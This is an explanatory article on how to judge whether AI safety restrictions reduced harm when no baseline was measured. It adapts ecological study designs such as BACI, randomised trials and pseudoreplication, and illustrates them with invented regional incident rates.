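# Evaluating safety interventions when no baseline was recorded

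## What is lost when nobody measured the starting point

A safety intervention is a measure taken to reduce harm. In artificial intelligence (AI), it may be a restriction, which limits who can use a system or what they can use it for, or a safeguard, which is a technical measure in or around the system, such as a filter on its answers. Impact evaluation examines whether harm fell after an intervention and whether the intervention was the reason. Evaluators normally start from a baseline, which is a set of measurements of the harm from before the intervention began. Restrictions on AI often have no baseline, because evaluators arrive after the rule takes effect and nobody recorded the harm before then.

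Ecologists have dealt with this kind of problem for about half a century. After a power station starts up or a tanker runs aground, someone wants to know how it affected the worms and fish nearby. Conservationists ask similar questions about nature reserves. Most of the methods that evaluators of AI restrictions can borrow, and much of the vocabulary, come from ecology and conservation.

### Why a count of harm is not enough

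Suppose a country restricts an AI system and investigators count 700 harmful incidents over the following year. If there would otherwise have been 1,200, the restriction prevented 500 incidents, but if there would have been 500, it added 200. What would have happened over the same period without the intervention is called the counterfactual. *Still Money for Nothing?* (Caruana, Bull and colleagues, 2026), a review of two decades of research on protected areas, defines an intervention's effect as the difference between the observed world and the counterfactual world. Nobody can observe the counterfactual world, so evaluators have to estimate it from something else, and the quality of a study depends mostly on what they choose.

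Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. A restriction on what a system may do should mainly change the last of these, but a newspaper campaign or a surge of new users can change the total just as much.

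For their own case study, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two instances, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Of the twelve, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite narratives, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of its users. Most of the increase presumably comes from those composites, and so from someone publishing an aggregate figure. If a restriction on chatbots had begun on 1 January 2025, comparing the raw totals would have suggested that it made the problem far worse.

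Dividing incident counts by use removes one of these distortions. If incidents fall from 12 to 7 per 10,000 sessions while use grows from 100,000 to 200,000 sessions, the count rises from 120 to 140 even though each session has become safer. But a rate of 7 per 10,000 is no more informative than a count of 700 to someone who does not know what the rate would otherwise have been.

### Six designs

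Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, sort the common ways of estimating an effect by three features: whether anyone measured the outcome before the intervention, whether there is a comparison group of people, places or systems that the intervention did not reach, and whether chance decided who went into which group. Ecologists call the comparison group the control and the affected group the impact group, which explains the names below.

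| Design | Baseline | Comparison group | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-only | No | No | No |
| Before-after | Yes | No | No |
| Control-impact | No | Yes | No |
| Before-after-control-impact (BACI) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Randomised control-impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Randomised BACI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An after-only study describes the affected group once the intervention is in place, so it gives no estimate of the intervention's effect. The 700 incidents above are an after-only result.

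A before-after study compares the affected group with its own past. It uses the past to estimate what would have happened without the intervention, so the evaluator must assume that nothing else important changed. *Environmental Design and Analysis in Marine Environmental Sampling* (Underwood, 1996), a manual for marine scientists, gives the standard reasons to doubt that assumption: worms on a stretch of seabed near a power station under construction may become scarcer because of the season, or because their numbers are falling along the entire coast.

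The mistake is easy to make with AI. Mengesha and colleagues label a harm "mitigating" when it becomes rarer per use while use grows, and they take this pattern to suggest that existing safeguards are working. The safeguards may be working, but the same pattern would appear if millions of new users had less risky purposes than the early adopters. Comparing two periods in a single population cannot distinguish between these explanations.

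A more careful before-after study, called an interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and compares later outcomes with the projection. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (2025) describes a case in which average outcomes after the launch of an AI system fall below the projected line, so the estimated effect is negative. A plain comparison of averages can miss this when outcomes were already improving before launch. But the projection requires a series of earlier measurements, so this method can't be used when none were recorded.

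Blumstein's *Why We Really Don't Care about the Evidence in Evidence-Based Decision Making* illustrates what a comparison group adds with a hypothetical programme that breeds animals in captivity and releases them. Predators killed every animal released last year. This year the managers train half of the animals to recognise predators and merely handle the other half. If the trained animals survive and the others die, the training worked. If survival improves in both halves, perhaps there was no predator around that year, or perhaps the handling itself helped. A manager who had trained all the animals and looked only at last year's deaths for comparison would have credited the training.

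Control-impact studies measure the intervention group and a comparison group only after the intervention, so the groups may have differed all along. A before-after-control-impact (BACI) study measures both groups before and after the intervention and compares their changes, which accounts for any difference that already existed.

If chance decides which group gets the intervention, the groups are alike on average at the start, even if nobody checked. This randomised control-impact design, which medical researchers call a randomised controlled trial, is the only design that gives an unbiased estimate without a baseline. Adding a baseline mainly makes the estimate more precise. After-only and before-after studies cannot be randomised because they have no second group.

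Christie and colleagues divide the error of any estimate into design bias, modelling bias and statistical noise. A bigger sample reduces the noise and better analysis reduces the modelling bias, but design bias stays until somebody collects the data differently. Weak designs are still the norm, and missing baselines also occur outside AI. Among 4,260 studies of conservation measures, they found that 23% used a before-after-control-impact (BACI) or randomised design, compared with 36% for social programmes. Caruana and colleagues looked at 614 studies of protected areas and found that half used after-only, before-after or control-impact designs. Only 20.5% combined a more formal method of ruling out rival explanations with outcome data from before protection began. The use of simple designs has dropped to about a third in the last five years.

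### The BACI formula, with an example

The usual BACI estimate is

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The invented figures below give harmful incidents per 10,000 sessions with an AI system in two regions over two periods. One region restricted the system between the periods.

| | Before | After | Change |
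|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted region | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Comparison region | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Restricted minus comparison | 3 | −1 | −4 |

The BACI estimate, in the bottom right corner, is −4. The comparison region improved by 1 with no restriction, so the evaluator assumes the restricted region would also have improved by 1, from 12 to 11. It reached 7 instead, which is 4 lower.

A before-after study uses only the top row and gives −5, which includes a drop of one incident per 10,000 sessions that would have happened anyway. A control-impact study uses only the "after" column and gives −1, because it doesn't adjust for the restricted region's higher starting rate. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, but their results differ because they use different counterfactuals: 12 for the before-after study, 8 for the control-impact study and 11 for BACI.

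The figure of 11 assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. The groups can start at different levels, so a region with 12 incidents can be compared with one with 9 if the same factors affect both equally. If harm in the restricted region was already dropping faster for some local reason, such as a police operation against fraudsters, then part of the −4 is due to that operation.

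No one can directly verify the assumption of parallel trends, because it concerns what would have happened without the intervention. Researchers instead look for signs that the groups were similar or moved together beforehand. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares countries whose users gained access to an AI writing tool on the platform with Australia, whose users did not. It reports that detected use of AI from outside the platform was similar in Australia and the other countries before the tool appeared, and cites this as support for parallel trends. A second analysis, which combined several untreated places into an artificial comparison group, agreed with the first. These checks are reassuring but not proof, and both require records from before the change.

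### The same example without a baseline

Without the "before" column, we have only the 7 in the restricted region and the 8 in the comparison region, so the only estimate of the effect we can compute is the difference between them, −1.

The missing quantity is the starting gap, meaning the restricted region's level before the restriction minus the comparison region's level at the same time. A little rearranging of the formula gives

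effect = (affected after − comparison after) − starting gap

With the invented figures, the estimated effect is −1 minus the starting gap. If the restricted region began 3 higher, as in the full table, the effect is −4. If the regions began level, it is −1. If the restricted region began 3 lower, at 6 against 9, then its rate rose to 7 while the other region's fell to 8, and the estimated effect is +2, meaning the restriction made matters worse. The surviving figures fit all three histories equally well, so the evaluator can't determine the size of the effect, or even its direction unless other evidence narrows down the starting gap.

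More data from the later period would not help. An evaluator could examine every session in both regions and confirm the 7 and the 8, but still not know the starting gap. Knowing why one region adopted the restriction may help somewhat. Authorities that act because harm is unusually bad probably start with a positive gap, in which case −1 understates the benefit. Authorities that act because they are cautious may have had little harm to begin with, in which case −1 overstates it.

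The parallel trends assumption also becomes harder to defend. An evaluator who had a year of monthly figures from before the restriction could plot them as two lines and see whether they moved together. Without those figures, the evaluator can only defend the assumption by arguing that the regions are similar.

### Where the design came from

The ecologist Green proposed a form of the BACI design in 1979 for cases like a pollutant flowing into a river. Researchers would sample one place upstream and one downstream, once before the discharge began and once after, and look for a change in the difference between them. Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker (1986), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, named the design and corrected a serious flaw in it. Animal numbers at any spot vary from week to week through storms, births and chance movements, and they do not vary identically in two places. With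 one visit before and one after, a researcher cannot tell an effect of the discharge from ordinary variation in the difference. Taking more samples on the same day does not help, because they don't show how the difference varies over time.

Their remedy was to visit both sites at the same time on many dates in each period, record the difference between them each time, and test whether the average difference changed between periods. Likewise, each of the four figures in the invented example is trustworthy only as an average over many weeks, with enough weekly detail to show how much the gap between the regions normally varies.

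The 1986 paper also describes two cases from the sea near the San Onofre nuclear power station in California, where a long baseline revealed problems that an evaluator without one would have missed. For one small crustacean-like animal, the researchers had nine years of counts from before the station started up. The difference between the sites was larger when the animals were abundant, which suggested that natural influences multiplied the numbers at both sites instead of adding to them. Taking logarithms largely fixed the problem. For a species of worm, the difference between the sites had been shrinking for thirty months before start-up. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues advise leaving such a species out of the analysis, because any later change might be a continuation of that trend.

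The choice between adding and multiplying also affects estimates from AI data. In the invented example, the comparison region's rate fell by one ninth. If the restricted region's rate would have fallen by the same proportion without the restriction, its counterfactual is about 10.7 instead of 11, and the effect is about −3.7 instead of −4. The difference is small here but would be much larger if the two regions had started with very different rates.

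Underwood argued that even the corrected design could never establish that the disturbance was responsible, because it used only one comparison site and populations in two places often diverge or converge with no human cause. He wanted several comparison sites, and would attribute a change to the disturbance only if it was large enough to stand out from the differences among them.

Ecologists also developed adaptive management, in which the people who run a policy monitor its results and use them to revise it. The approach is active if they vary the policy to learn from it, and passive if they only compare its results with earlier ones or with whatever untreated cases happen to exist.

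### Why AI restrictions start without a baseline

One reason baselines are missing is that restrictions often follow an emergency. Underwood notes that simple before-after comparisons are common after oil spills, provided that some earlier information happens to exist. Spills are unexpected, so nobody samples the beach beforehand to prepare for one. An authority that restricts an AI system because of an alarming incident similarly has little time to measure anything before it acts, and good reason not to wait. Any figures from the weeks just before the decision should be interpreted cautiously, because those weeks were probably unusually bad and some of the later improvement might have happened without the restriction.

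The other reason is that measurement often begins with the restriction. A filter that blocks dangerous requests also counts them, so its log has no data from before it was installed. Laws can likewise create both the obligations an evaluator might want to assess and the reports needed to assess them. Mengesha and colleagues describe duties to report serious AI incidents in the European Union's AI Act, in California's law on frontier AI and, from 2027, in New York's. The Californian and New York laws apply only to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. They do not require anyone to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports as of May 2026.

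Evaluators also lack general statistics to use in place of a missing baseline. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warns that there is still limited data on how common and severe AI harms are for the vast majority of risks.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, describes better practice. It is about public bodies introducing AI systems rather than limits on those systems, but most of its advice on baselines applies to limits too. It advises evaluators to decide early which outcomes matter most, find out what data is already being collected, and change existing monitoring systems where necessary so that they capture the right figures before roll-out begins. If the evaluation will compare the new arrangement with business as usual, someone should write down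 exactly what business as usual consists of while it still exists.

The guidance describes three obstacles. An AI system may enable an entirely new activity, which leaves the relevant baseline unclear. It may take over work that involves judgement, which is hard to score. Digital systems also go live quickly, which leaves less time to plan an evaluation, and a restriction can take effect just as fast. For the two invented regions, following this advice would have meant agreeing on a definition of a harmful incident, extracting several months of session and incident records for both, and using the same counting method before and after the restriction began. If the provider already holds the logs, these steps need not delay the restriction for long.

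Random assignment can partly make up for an unknown starting point, as one of the guidance's hypothetical cases shows. A department randomly selects some of its grant officers to use an AI system that flags possible fraud. The officers with the system and those without it each assess around 20,000 applications. Those with the system reject 10% and the others reject 5%, a difference of about 1,000 applications, while the rate of successful appeals is the same in both groups. The department can reasonably conclude that the system led to more correct rejections. But it never knew how many fraudulent applications its officers had been approving before, so it cannot tell whether those 1,000 were most of the fraud or a small part of it.

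Most evaluators of AI restrictions will have neither random assignment nor earlier figures. When baseline information is hard to define or measure, the UK government recommends that evaluators work out what they can still collect retrospectively and reserve expensive data collection for the outcomes the evaluation most depends on.

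## What counts as a valid experiment

Before deciding what to collect, an evaluator needs to know what kind of test would justify saying that a restriction reduced harm. By the standard of Ronald Fisher, a statistician who worked on crop trials at the Rothamsted research station in England in the 1920s, a valid experiment needs a control, replication and random assignment. Measurements from before the treatment help, but Fisher did not require them. An evaluator without a baseline can therefore still run a valid experiment if someone is willing to assign the restriction at random.

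### Fisher's three requirements

The control is the comparison group, which shows what would have changed without the treatment. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, adds that controls can separate the effects of a treatment from those of the procedure that delivers it. When researchers inject mice with a drug dissolved in salt water, they inject other mice with salt water alone, in case the injection itself has an effect. A restriction on AI often comes with warning notices and publicity, so a careful trial might include some users who see the notice but keep full access.

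Replication means applying the treatment separately to several experimental units and leaving several others as controls. A unit is whatever receives the treatment as a whole, such as a plot, pond, person or country. Any two ponds differ, and something unusual may happen to either during the experiment. With several ponds in each group, researchers can see how much ponds vary under the same treatment and judge whether the difference between the groups is larger than that. Fisher thought replication was the only way to find this out.

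Random assignment stops experimenters from favouring one group, even unconsciously. It also justifies the significance test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. That calculation is reliable only if the treatments were assigned at random.

Hurlbert also wants the treated and untreated units mixed in space. He imagines eight aquariums in a row, with the pesticide DDT in the four on the left. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde at the right end for an afternoon, the fumes harm the plankton in the untreated tanks, and the researchers wrongly conclude that DDT is good for plankton. Random assignment usually mixes the units well enough, but it can fail when there are few units. With four treated and four untreated units in a row, there is a 3% chance that the two groups end up at opposite ends, and with three of each the chance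 is 10%. An evaluator choosing three of six provinces for a restriction would do better to pair neighbouring provinces and toss a coin to choose one from each pair.

### Why a baseline is not among them

The figures of 7 and 8 for the two invented regions were uninformative because nobody knew the starting gap between the regions. If the region that got the restriction had been chosen at random, the expected starting gap would have been zero.

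Randomly assigned groups will not start with exactly the same harm rate, but the gap shrinks as the number of units grows. Suppose harm rates across towns have a standard deviation of 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions. If an evaluator randomly assigns two towns to each group, the groups' starting rates will typically differ by about 3, which could easily hide or mimic an effect. With fifty towns in each group, the typical gap is 0.6, and the significance test already allows for a gap of that size.

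The psychologist Donald Campbell and the statistician Julian Stanley made the same point in 1963, in a handbook chapter on educational research that gave many designs their standard names. They called the randomised control-impact design the posttest-only control group design and counted it as a true experiment. They considered measuring outcomes before the intervention a habit of researchers rather than a necessity.

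Campbell and Stanley did not count the one-shot case study (an after-only study) or the static-group comparison (a control-impact study without random assignment) as true experiments. A static-group comparison can produce the same table of figures as a posttest-only experiment, because the two differ only in how the units came to be in their groups, which the figures do not show. An evaluator who inherits a dataset with no baseline should therefore find out who decided where the intervention would apply, and why.

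Randomised trials are also more common than people outside medicine tend to assume. *How Conservation Practice Can Generate Evidence* (2022) reports more than 1,400 of them in a database of conservation studies, about 17% of the total. Many test something simple, such as whether swifts prefer nest boxes with a moulded hollow inside.

### Counting one restriction many times

Hurlbert divides experiments into manipulative and mensurative ones. In a manipulative experiment, different units get different treatments, and the experimenter can assign them at random. A mensurative experiment consists only of measuring at one or more places or times. Comparing how fast leaves rot at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake is mensurative, because nobody can assign a depth to a spot on the lake bed. Comparing a country that chose to restrict an AI system with one that did not is mensurative for the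 same reason.

Now suppose the researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a clear difference. This shows that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, since two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Treating the eight bags as eight independent tests of depth is what Hurlbert calls pseudoreplication, which means using many measurements of one unit as if they came from many separately treated units.

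Another of his examples shows how much damage this does. One half of a field averages 52 beetles per square metre and the other averages 50. Researchers spray one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. With three samples from each half, they have a 6% chance of wrongly finding a significant effect, close to the 5% they intended. With 100 samples the chance is 42%, and with 300 it is 88%, because taking more samples makes the test more likely to detect the difference that already existed between the halves. If they instead spray randomly chosen small plots all over the field, the chance of wrongly finding an effect stays at 5% however many plots they use.

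Hurlbert checked 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used significance tests. Fisher made the same mistake in his 1923 analysis of a potato trial. Half of the land had manure and the other half had none, but he tested for an effect of manure as though he had many independently manured plots. He soon realised the error, and his 1925 textbook used the data from the manured half without mentioning the other.

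The same mistake is easy to make with AI services, and on a much larger scale, because they log everything. A country that imposes a restriction is one treated unit, and so is a company that adds a safeguard for all its users, however many sessions it logs. If the regions with 7 and 8 incidents per 10,000 sessions had equal true rates and every session were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in a hundred with a million sessions in each region, and practically never with ten million. An evaluator could mistake this for overwhelming evidence that the intervention worked, when it is only evidence that the regions differ, and they may have differed by the same amount for years.

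The unit can be hard to identify in less extreme cases. *Effectively integrating experiments into conservation practice* (Ockendon, Amano and colleagues, 2021) describes a nature reserve testing signs that ask walkers to keep dogs on leads. Several dogs with one walker count as one observation, because one person decides whether to let them all loose. Likewise, fifty conversations with one chatbot user count as one observation if the trial assigns the restriction by user. Separate companies may not be separate units either. If their apps run on the same underlying model, a single update can change all of them at once. Hurlbert describes a similar problem with aquariums that share a water supply, where one contaminated pipe affects every tank in a group.

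Even a study with several true units can go wrong if the analysis pools the individuals within them. In an invented study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, researchers keep foxes out of two plots and leave two open. In one pair of plots, 63% and 56% of the voles are male, and in the other pair 60% and 43%. Pooling the voles in each pair gives 61% against 44%, a statistically significant difference. That difference comes entirely from the plot at 43%, where the researchers caught 227 of the 252 voles in its pair. Averaging the plots instead gives 59.5% against 51.5%, and two plots on each side are far too few to distinguish that difference from chance. Similarly, a study of four AI companies that pools all their users will mostly reflect whichever company is largest.

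### Can a single case ever be tested?

Taken strictly, this argument invalidates most environmental impact assessments, because there is usually only one affected site, such as a single power station on one stretch of coast. Hurlbert accepted that consequence. He objected to significance tests on Green's upstream-and-downstream design because the difference between any two stretches of river is always growing or shrinking. He thought researchers in that position should publish graphs and tables without significance tests.

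Stewart-Oaten and colleagues wrote their 1986 paper partly as a reply, arguing that much depends on correctly identifying what the assessment is trying to estimate. An assessor wants to know whether a particular power station has affected a particular population. Building five more power stations and assigning them at random would instead tell us about the effects of power stations in general. For the single case, the relevant quantity is the long-run average abundance that local conditions tend to produce, rather than the number of animals present on a given day. A discharge matters if it shifts that average, and the repeated visits they recommended to both sites provide the standard for judging whether it has.

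The reply from Stewart-Oaten and his colleagues requires a comparison site far enough away to escape the discharge but close enough to share the same weather, and sampling dates that are roughly independent of one another. Successive samples from one place tend to resemble each other, and Hurlbert called treating them as independent "temporal pseudoreplication". If a wave of AI-assisted fraud lasts two months, eight weekly figures from those months are closer to one observation than to eight.

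Hurlbert wrote *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* in 2004 in reply to a critic who had called pseudoreplication a false issue. In it, he conceded that some valid tests need only one unit per treatment. For example, if researchers give each of several plots a different dose of fertiliser, they can fit a line through the yields and use the scatter around it to judge whether the slope could be due to chance. An authority could do the same by setting a different daily limit on use in each of several regions. Hurlbert also wrote that nobody should automatically reject an experiment for lacking replication.

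He had already praised two such studies in 1984, one of a deforested valley at Hubbard Brook in the United States and one of fertilised lakes in Canada. Both convinced ecologists with hardly any significance tests. Ockendon and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a single treated unit may be acceptable when the effect is large compared with natural variation, but is unlikely to be informative on its own when the effect is small. Taking a chatbot offline may have a large effect on how much people use it, but is likely to have a much smaller effect on fraud or self-harm, which have many other causes.

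Single cases can also provide useful evidence when combined. Ockendon and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 islands where conservationists had eradicated invasive mammals. Each island was one unreplicated case, but together they showed that most seabird populations had grown. Hurlbert is more sceptical about pooling cases, because combining very noisy estimates tends to give another noisy estimate.

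The 1986 reply is of limited help to an evaluator with no baseline, because it relies on repeated samples from both before and after the discharge. The evaluator would need to recover older records or persuade the authority to lift the restriction temporarily.

### Four kinds of validity

Campbell and his later collaborators distinguished four ways a conclusion can be sound or unsound. Suppose a country requires voice-cloning services to check that the speaker has consented, and reports of phone fraud fall from 40 one month to 31 the next.

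Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the figures show a real difference. The figures here may not, because counts of this size often vary by nine from month to month by chance.

Internal validity concerns whether the restriction caused the difference. If, in the same month, the banks began phoning customers to confirm large transfers, the calls might have caused the entire fall, even if it is far too large to be due to chance.

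A study has construct validity if it measures the things named in its conclusion. An evaluator who uses police reports to measure fraud could mistake a drop in reporting for a drop in fraud if victims become too embarrassed to report that a cloned voice fooled them. The same problem can affect the restriction being evaluated. If no service carries out the consent checks, the evaluator has measured the effect of an unenforced law rather than the effect of the checks.

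External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places and times. The rule may have worked because fraudsters relied on two commercial services. If so, the result is weak evidence that it would work in a country where fraudsters run free cloning software on their own computers.

### What random assignment does not fix

Random assignment mainly secures internal validity, and in AI studies it can fail to do even that. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers with experience of human uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised controlled trials. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

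Contamination is a recurring difficulty. It happens when people in the control group use the AI system they are supposed to do without. Patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug on their own, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Spillover is a less direct version, in which participants with access share what they learned with classmates or colleagues without it. Both tend to make the two groups more alike, which shrinks the measured effect. An uplift study then understates how dangerous a system is, and a trial of a restriction understates how well the restriction works.

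The small effect in that second result is accurate if users in the restricted group switch to a rival chatbot and could do so just as easily under the real rule. If the real rule would also cover the rivals, the trial underestimates its effect.

Researchers try to limit contamination by lending out locked-down laptops, blocking websites, or letting participants admit to cheating at the end without penalty. Paskov and colleagues note that paying participants for good results makes them try as hard as people would in real life, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

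The system may also change during the study. One interviewee's team planned a cybersecurity experiment around a public model, but after an update the model refused many more requests, and the team had no access to the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants evenly, the comparison may still be valid, though the result now describes a changing system. If it reaches only some of them, the groups may also differ in a way the researchers did not intend. Providers could prevent this by keeping one version available for the length of a study.

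Participants usually know whether they have AI help, so their expectations may affect how they perform. People who know they are using a restricted chatbot might become more cautious, or more determined to get round the restrictions. Researchers can at least avoid telling whoever marks the results which group each participant was in.

Other problems limit how far the result generalizes. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals with different motives. They also have to choose one route to a harmful outcome, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. Uplift may also change as people gain skill. One interviewee expected complete novices to show little uplift at first but perhaps much more after six months of practice. Even a trial that gives the right answer for its participants at the time could therefore be a poor guide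 to the following year.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Evaluators can avoid a good deal of trouble by deciding in advance which sentence their evidence will allow them to write.

| Evidence | What it needs | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Chance assigned the restriction among enough independent units | The restriction reduced harm by about this much, for these people in this period |
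| Quasi-experiment | No random assignment, but a comparison and a stated way of handling starting differences and other causes | The restriction reduced harm by about this much, if the stated assumptions hold |
| Descriptive record | Counts, logs or case histories with no credible counterfactual | Harm was at this level, or changed by this much, while the restriction applied |

In matching, a typical quasi-experimental method, analysts judge whether a reserve prevents deforestation by comparing it with unprotected forest that is equally remote, because people rarely clear remote forest whether or not it is protected. *How Conservation Practice Can Generate Evidence* notes that matching only works if no unmeasured difference between the groups affects the outcome. Gradual releases of AI products offer another opportunity. According to one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, companies often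 release products in phases anyway, and if server capacity determines who waits, the people still waiting may make a fair comparison group.

A study can drop to a lower row. If half the control group in a randomised trial did not follow their assignment, the trial still gives a fair estimate of the effect of being assigned to a group, but estimating the effect of the AI system itself requires further assumptions. A descriptive record, however, can occasionally support more than the table allows. If no migratory fish live above a dam, and fish and spawn appear there after engineers remove it, hardly anyone would insist on monitoring a second river, because the removal opened a direct route upstream and nothing else is likely to have put the fish there. By contrast, if tree seedlings multiply after a deer cull, good weather or a collapse in the number of rabbits could be responsible, and the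 record alone is not enough to rule them out.

Most restrictions on AI resemble the deer cull. Comparing the two invented regions using the full table, including its "before" column, would count as a quasi-experiment that depends on parallel trends. An evaluator who has only the 7 and the 8 has a descriptive record, and can report that the restricted region had the lower rate, but not that the restriction lowered it.

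## How much error a missing baseline adds

An evaluator comparing groups with no baseline and no random assignment could still draw useful conclusions if they knew how wrong such comparisons usually are. Several research groups have tried to measure this error, mostly by taking studies with good data and working out what result a weaker design would have given.

### Throwing away data on purpose

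Christie and colleagues ran a test of this kind in their 2020 study. They looked for BACI studies of how an environmental change or a conservation action affected the number, size or breeding success of animals or plants. They asked the researchers behind 96 of these studies for their raw data and obtained 49 usable datasets. Most datasets covered several species or outcomes, which gave 1,036 effects to estimate.

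For each effect, the team calculated a BACI estimate from all the data. They then calculated a before-after estimate from the affected sites alone and a control-impact estimate from the later measurements alone. All three estimates describe the same organisms in the same places, so any disagreement between them must come from the design, the statistical method or chance.

They expressed each effect as the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means no effect, and −0.69 means that the intervention halved the population. Nobody knew the true effects, so the team had to infer each design's bias from the pattern of disagreements, using a statistical model in which

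estimate = true effect + design bias + noise

The model assumes that a design's bias varies between effects and averages zero. The bias measure is the standard deviation of this bias across effects, so a larger figure means a less trustworthy design. The brackets below give 95% credible intervals, which probably contain the true figure if the model is right.

| Design | Bias, non-randomised data | Bias, randomised data |
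|---|---|---|
| Before-after | 0.645 (0.573 to 0.720) | 0.773 (0.699 to 0.846) |
| Control-impact | 0.091 (0.008 to 0.137) | 0.005 (0.002 to 0.008) |
| BACI, difference-in-differences | 0.017 (0.004 to 0.049) | 0.029 (0.005 to 0.097) |
| BACI, covariance adjustment | 0.049 (0.005 to 0.128) | 0.005 (0.002 to 0.008) |

Covariance adjustment is another way to use a baseline. The analyst uses the earlier measurements to help predict the later ones, instead of subtracting the earlier from the later.

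In the non-randomised data, a bias of one standard deviation would multiply or divide the estimated ratio by about 1.9 in a before-after study, 1.10 in a control-impact study and 1.02 in a before-after control-impact (BACI) study with difference-in-differences. About a third of biases would be larger than one standard deviation. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.700, so the typical bias of a before-after study was nearly as large as the typical true effect.

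In these data, losing the comparison group added far more bias than losing the baseline. The bias of a before-after study was about seven times that of a control-impact study. Randomly choosing which sites were affected reduced the control-impact bias to 0.005, which fits Fisher's view that a valid experiment does not need a baseline. Random assignment does not reduce the bias of a before-after study, because that design does not use the comparison group.

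### Reasons to doubt the ranking

The simple disagreements between designs look much less one-sided than the bias figures. In the non-randomised data, discarding the baseline changed the sign of the difference-in-differences estimate for 30% of effects, turning an apparent benefit into an apparent harm or the reverse. Discarding the comparison group changed it for 25%, so losing the baseline was slightly worse by this measure.

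The two results can both be true because the model separates bias from noise. Many of the estimates were very uncertain, and the 95% confidence intervals of the control-impact and difference-in-differences estimates failed to overlap for only 5% of effects, so the model can treat most of their disagreement as noise. The model's estimate of the noise variance in the non-randomised data was also about 1.8 times what standard calculations gave. But an evaluator's single estimate contains both bias and noise, so the total error of a control-impact study is larger than 0.091 suggests.

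The assumption that bias averages to zero is a bigger problem. Christie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify it without randomised experiments as a benchmark, and they advise caution about the exact values. If every design overestimated an effect by the same amount, the model would include the excess in its estimate of the true effect. Averaging many studies would also not remove bias that runs in one direction for a whole class of interventions, which could happen if governments mostly restrict AI systems where harm is already high.

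The 49 datasets are not a representative sample. The team did not search systematically and could use only data that other researchers were willing and able to share. They point out that some of those researchers may have chosen a BACI design because they expected other causes of change to affect their results. In that case, the weaker designs would look worse here than in an average study.

### A simulation with a different ranking

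In a simulation, the true effect is known because the researchers set it. For *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses* (2019), Christie, Amano and colleagues simulated an animal population whose density changed abruptly after a disturbance. They used 47 ecological datasets to set realistic values for the changes over time and the starting differences between sites, then ran 125 million simulated studies.

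Before-after studies got the direction of the effect right about 76.3% of the time, control-impact studies about 74.7%, and BACI studies at least 94.1%. After-only studies got it right 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. The differences were larger when the estimate also had to be within 30% of the true effect. BACI studies met both criteria at least 65.6% of the time, compared with roughly 22% for before-after studies and 20% for control-impact studies.

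In the simulation, losing the baseline was slightly worse than losing the comparison group. This is partly because the input for the starting ratio between the comparison sites and the affected sites had a standard deviation of 0.31, while the input for the comparison sites' proportional change over time had a standard deviation of only 0.18. The simulation counted all of the starting gap as error, whereas the later model presumably treated much of it as noise.

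If parallel trends holds, a missing baseline adds more error than a missing comparison group when the starting gap is larger than the comparison group's change over time. In the invented example of the two regions, the gap was 3 and the change was only 1, so the missing baseline added more error. Before-after studies, which lack a comparison group, did much worse when the team increased the comparison sites' change over time, and control-impact studies, which lack a baseline, did much worse when the team increased the starting gap.

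Larger samples hardly helped the weaker designs. When the number of sites rose from two to 50 of each kind, the share of estimates that were in the right direction and within 30% of the true effect rose by 26.7 percentage points for BACI studies but by only 0.3 points for control-impact studies. The control-impact studies' confidence intervals narrowed around a biased estimate, so they contained the true effect less often. With two sites of each kind, about 45% of BACI studies could not distinguish the effect from zero, although only about 1% gave a statistically significant result in the wrong direction.

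The simulation favored BACI, however, because it defined the true effect as the change at the affected sites minus the change at the comparison sites. This is the BACI formula applied to the true densities, so parallel trends held by definition and BACI could not show any design bias. That assumption can fail in a real study, so the simulation is better evidence of the simpler designs' weaknesses than of BACI's reliability.

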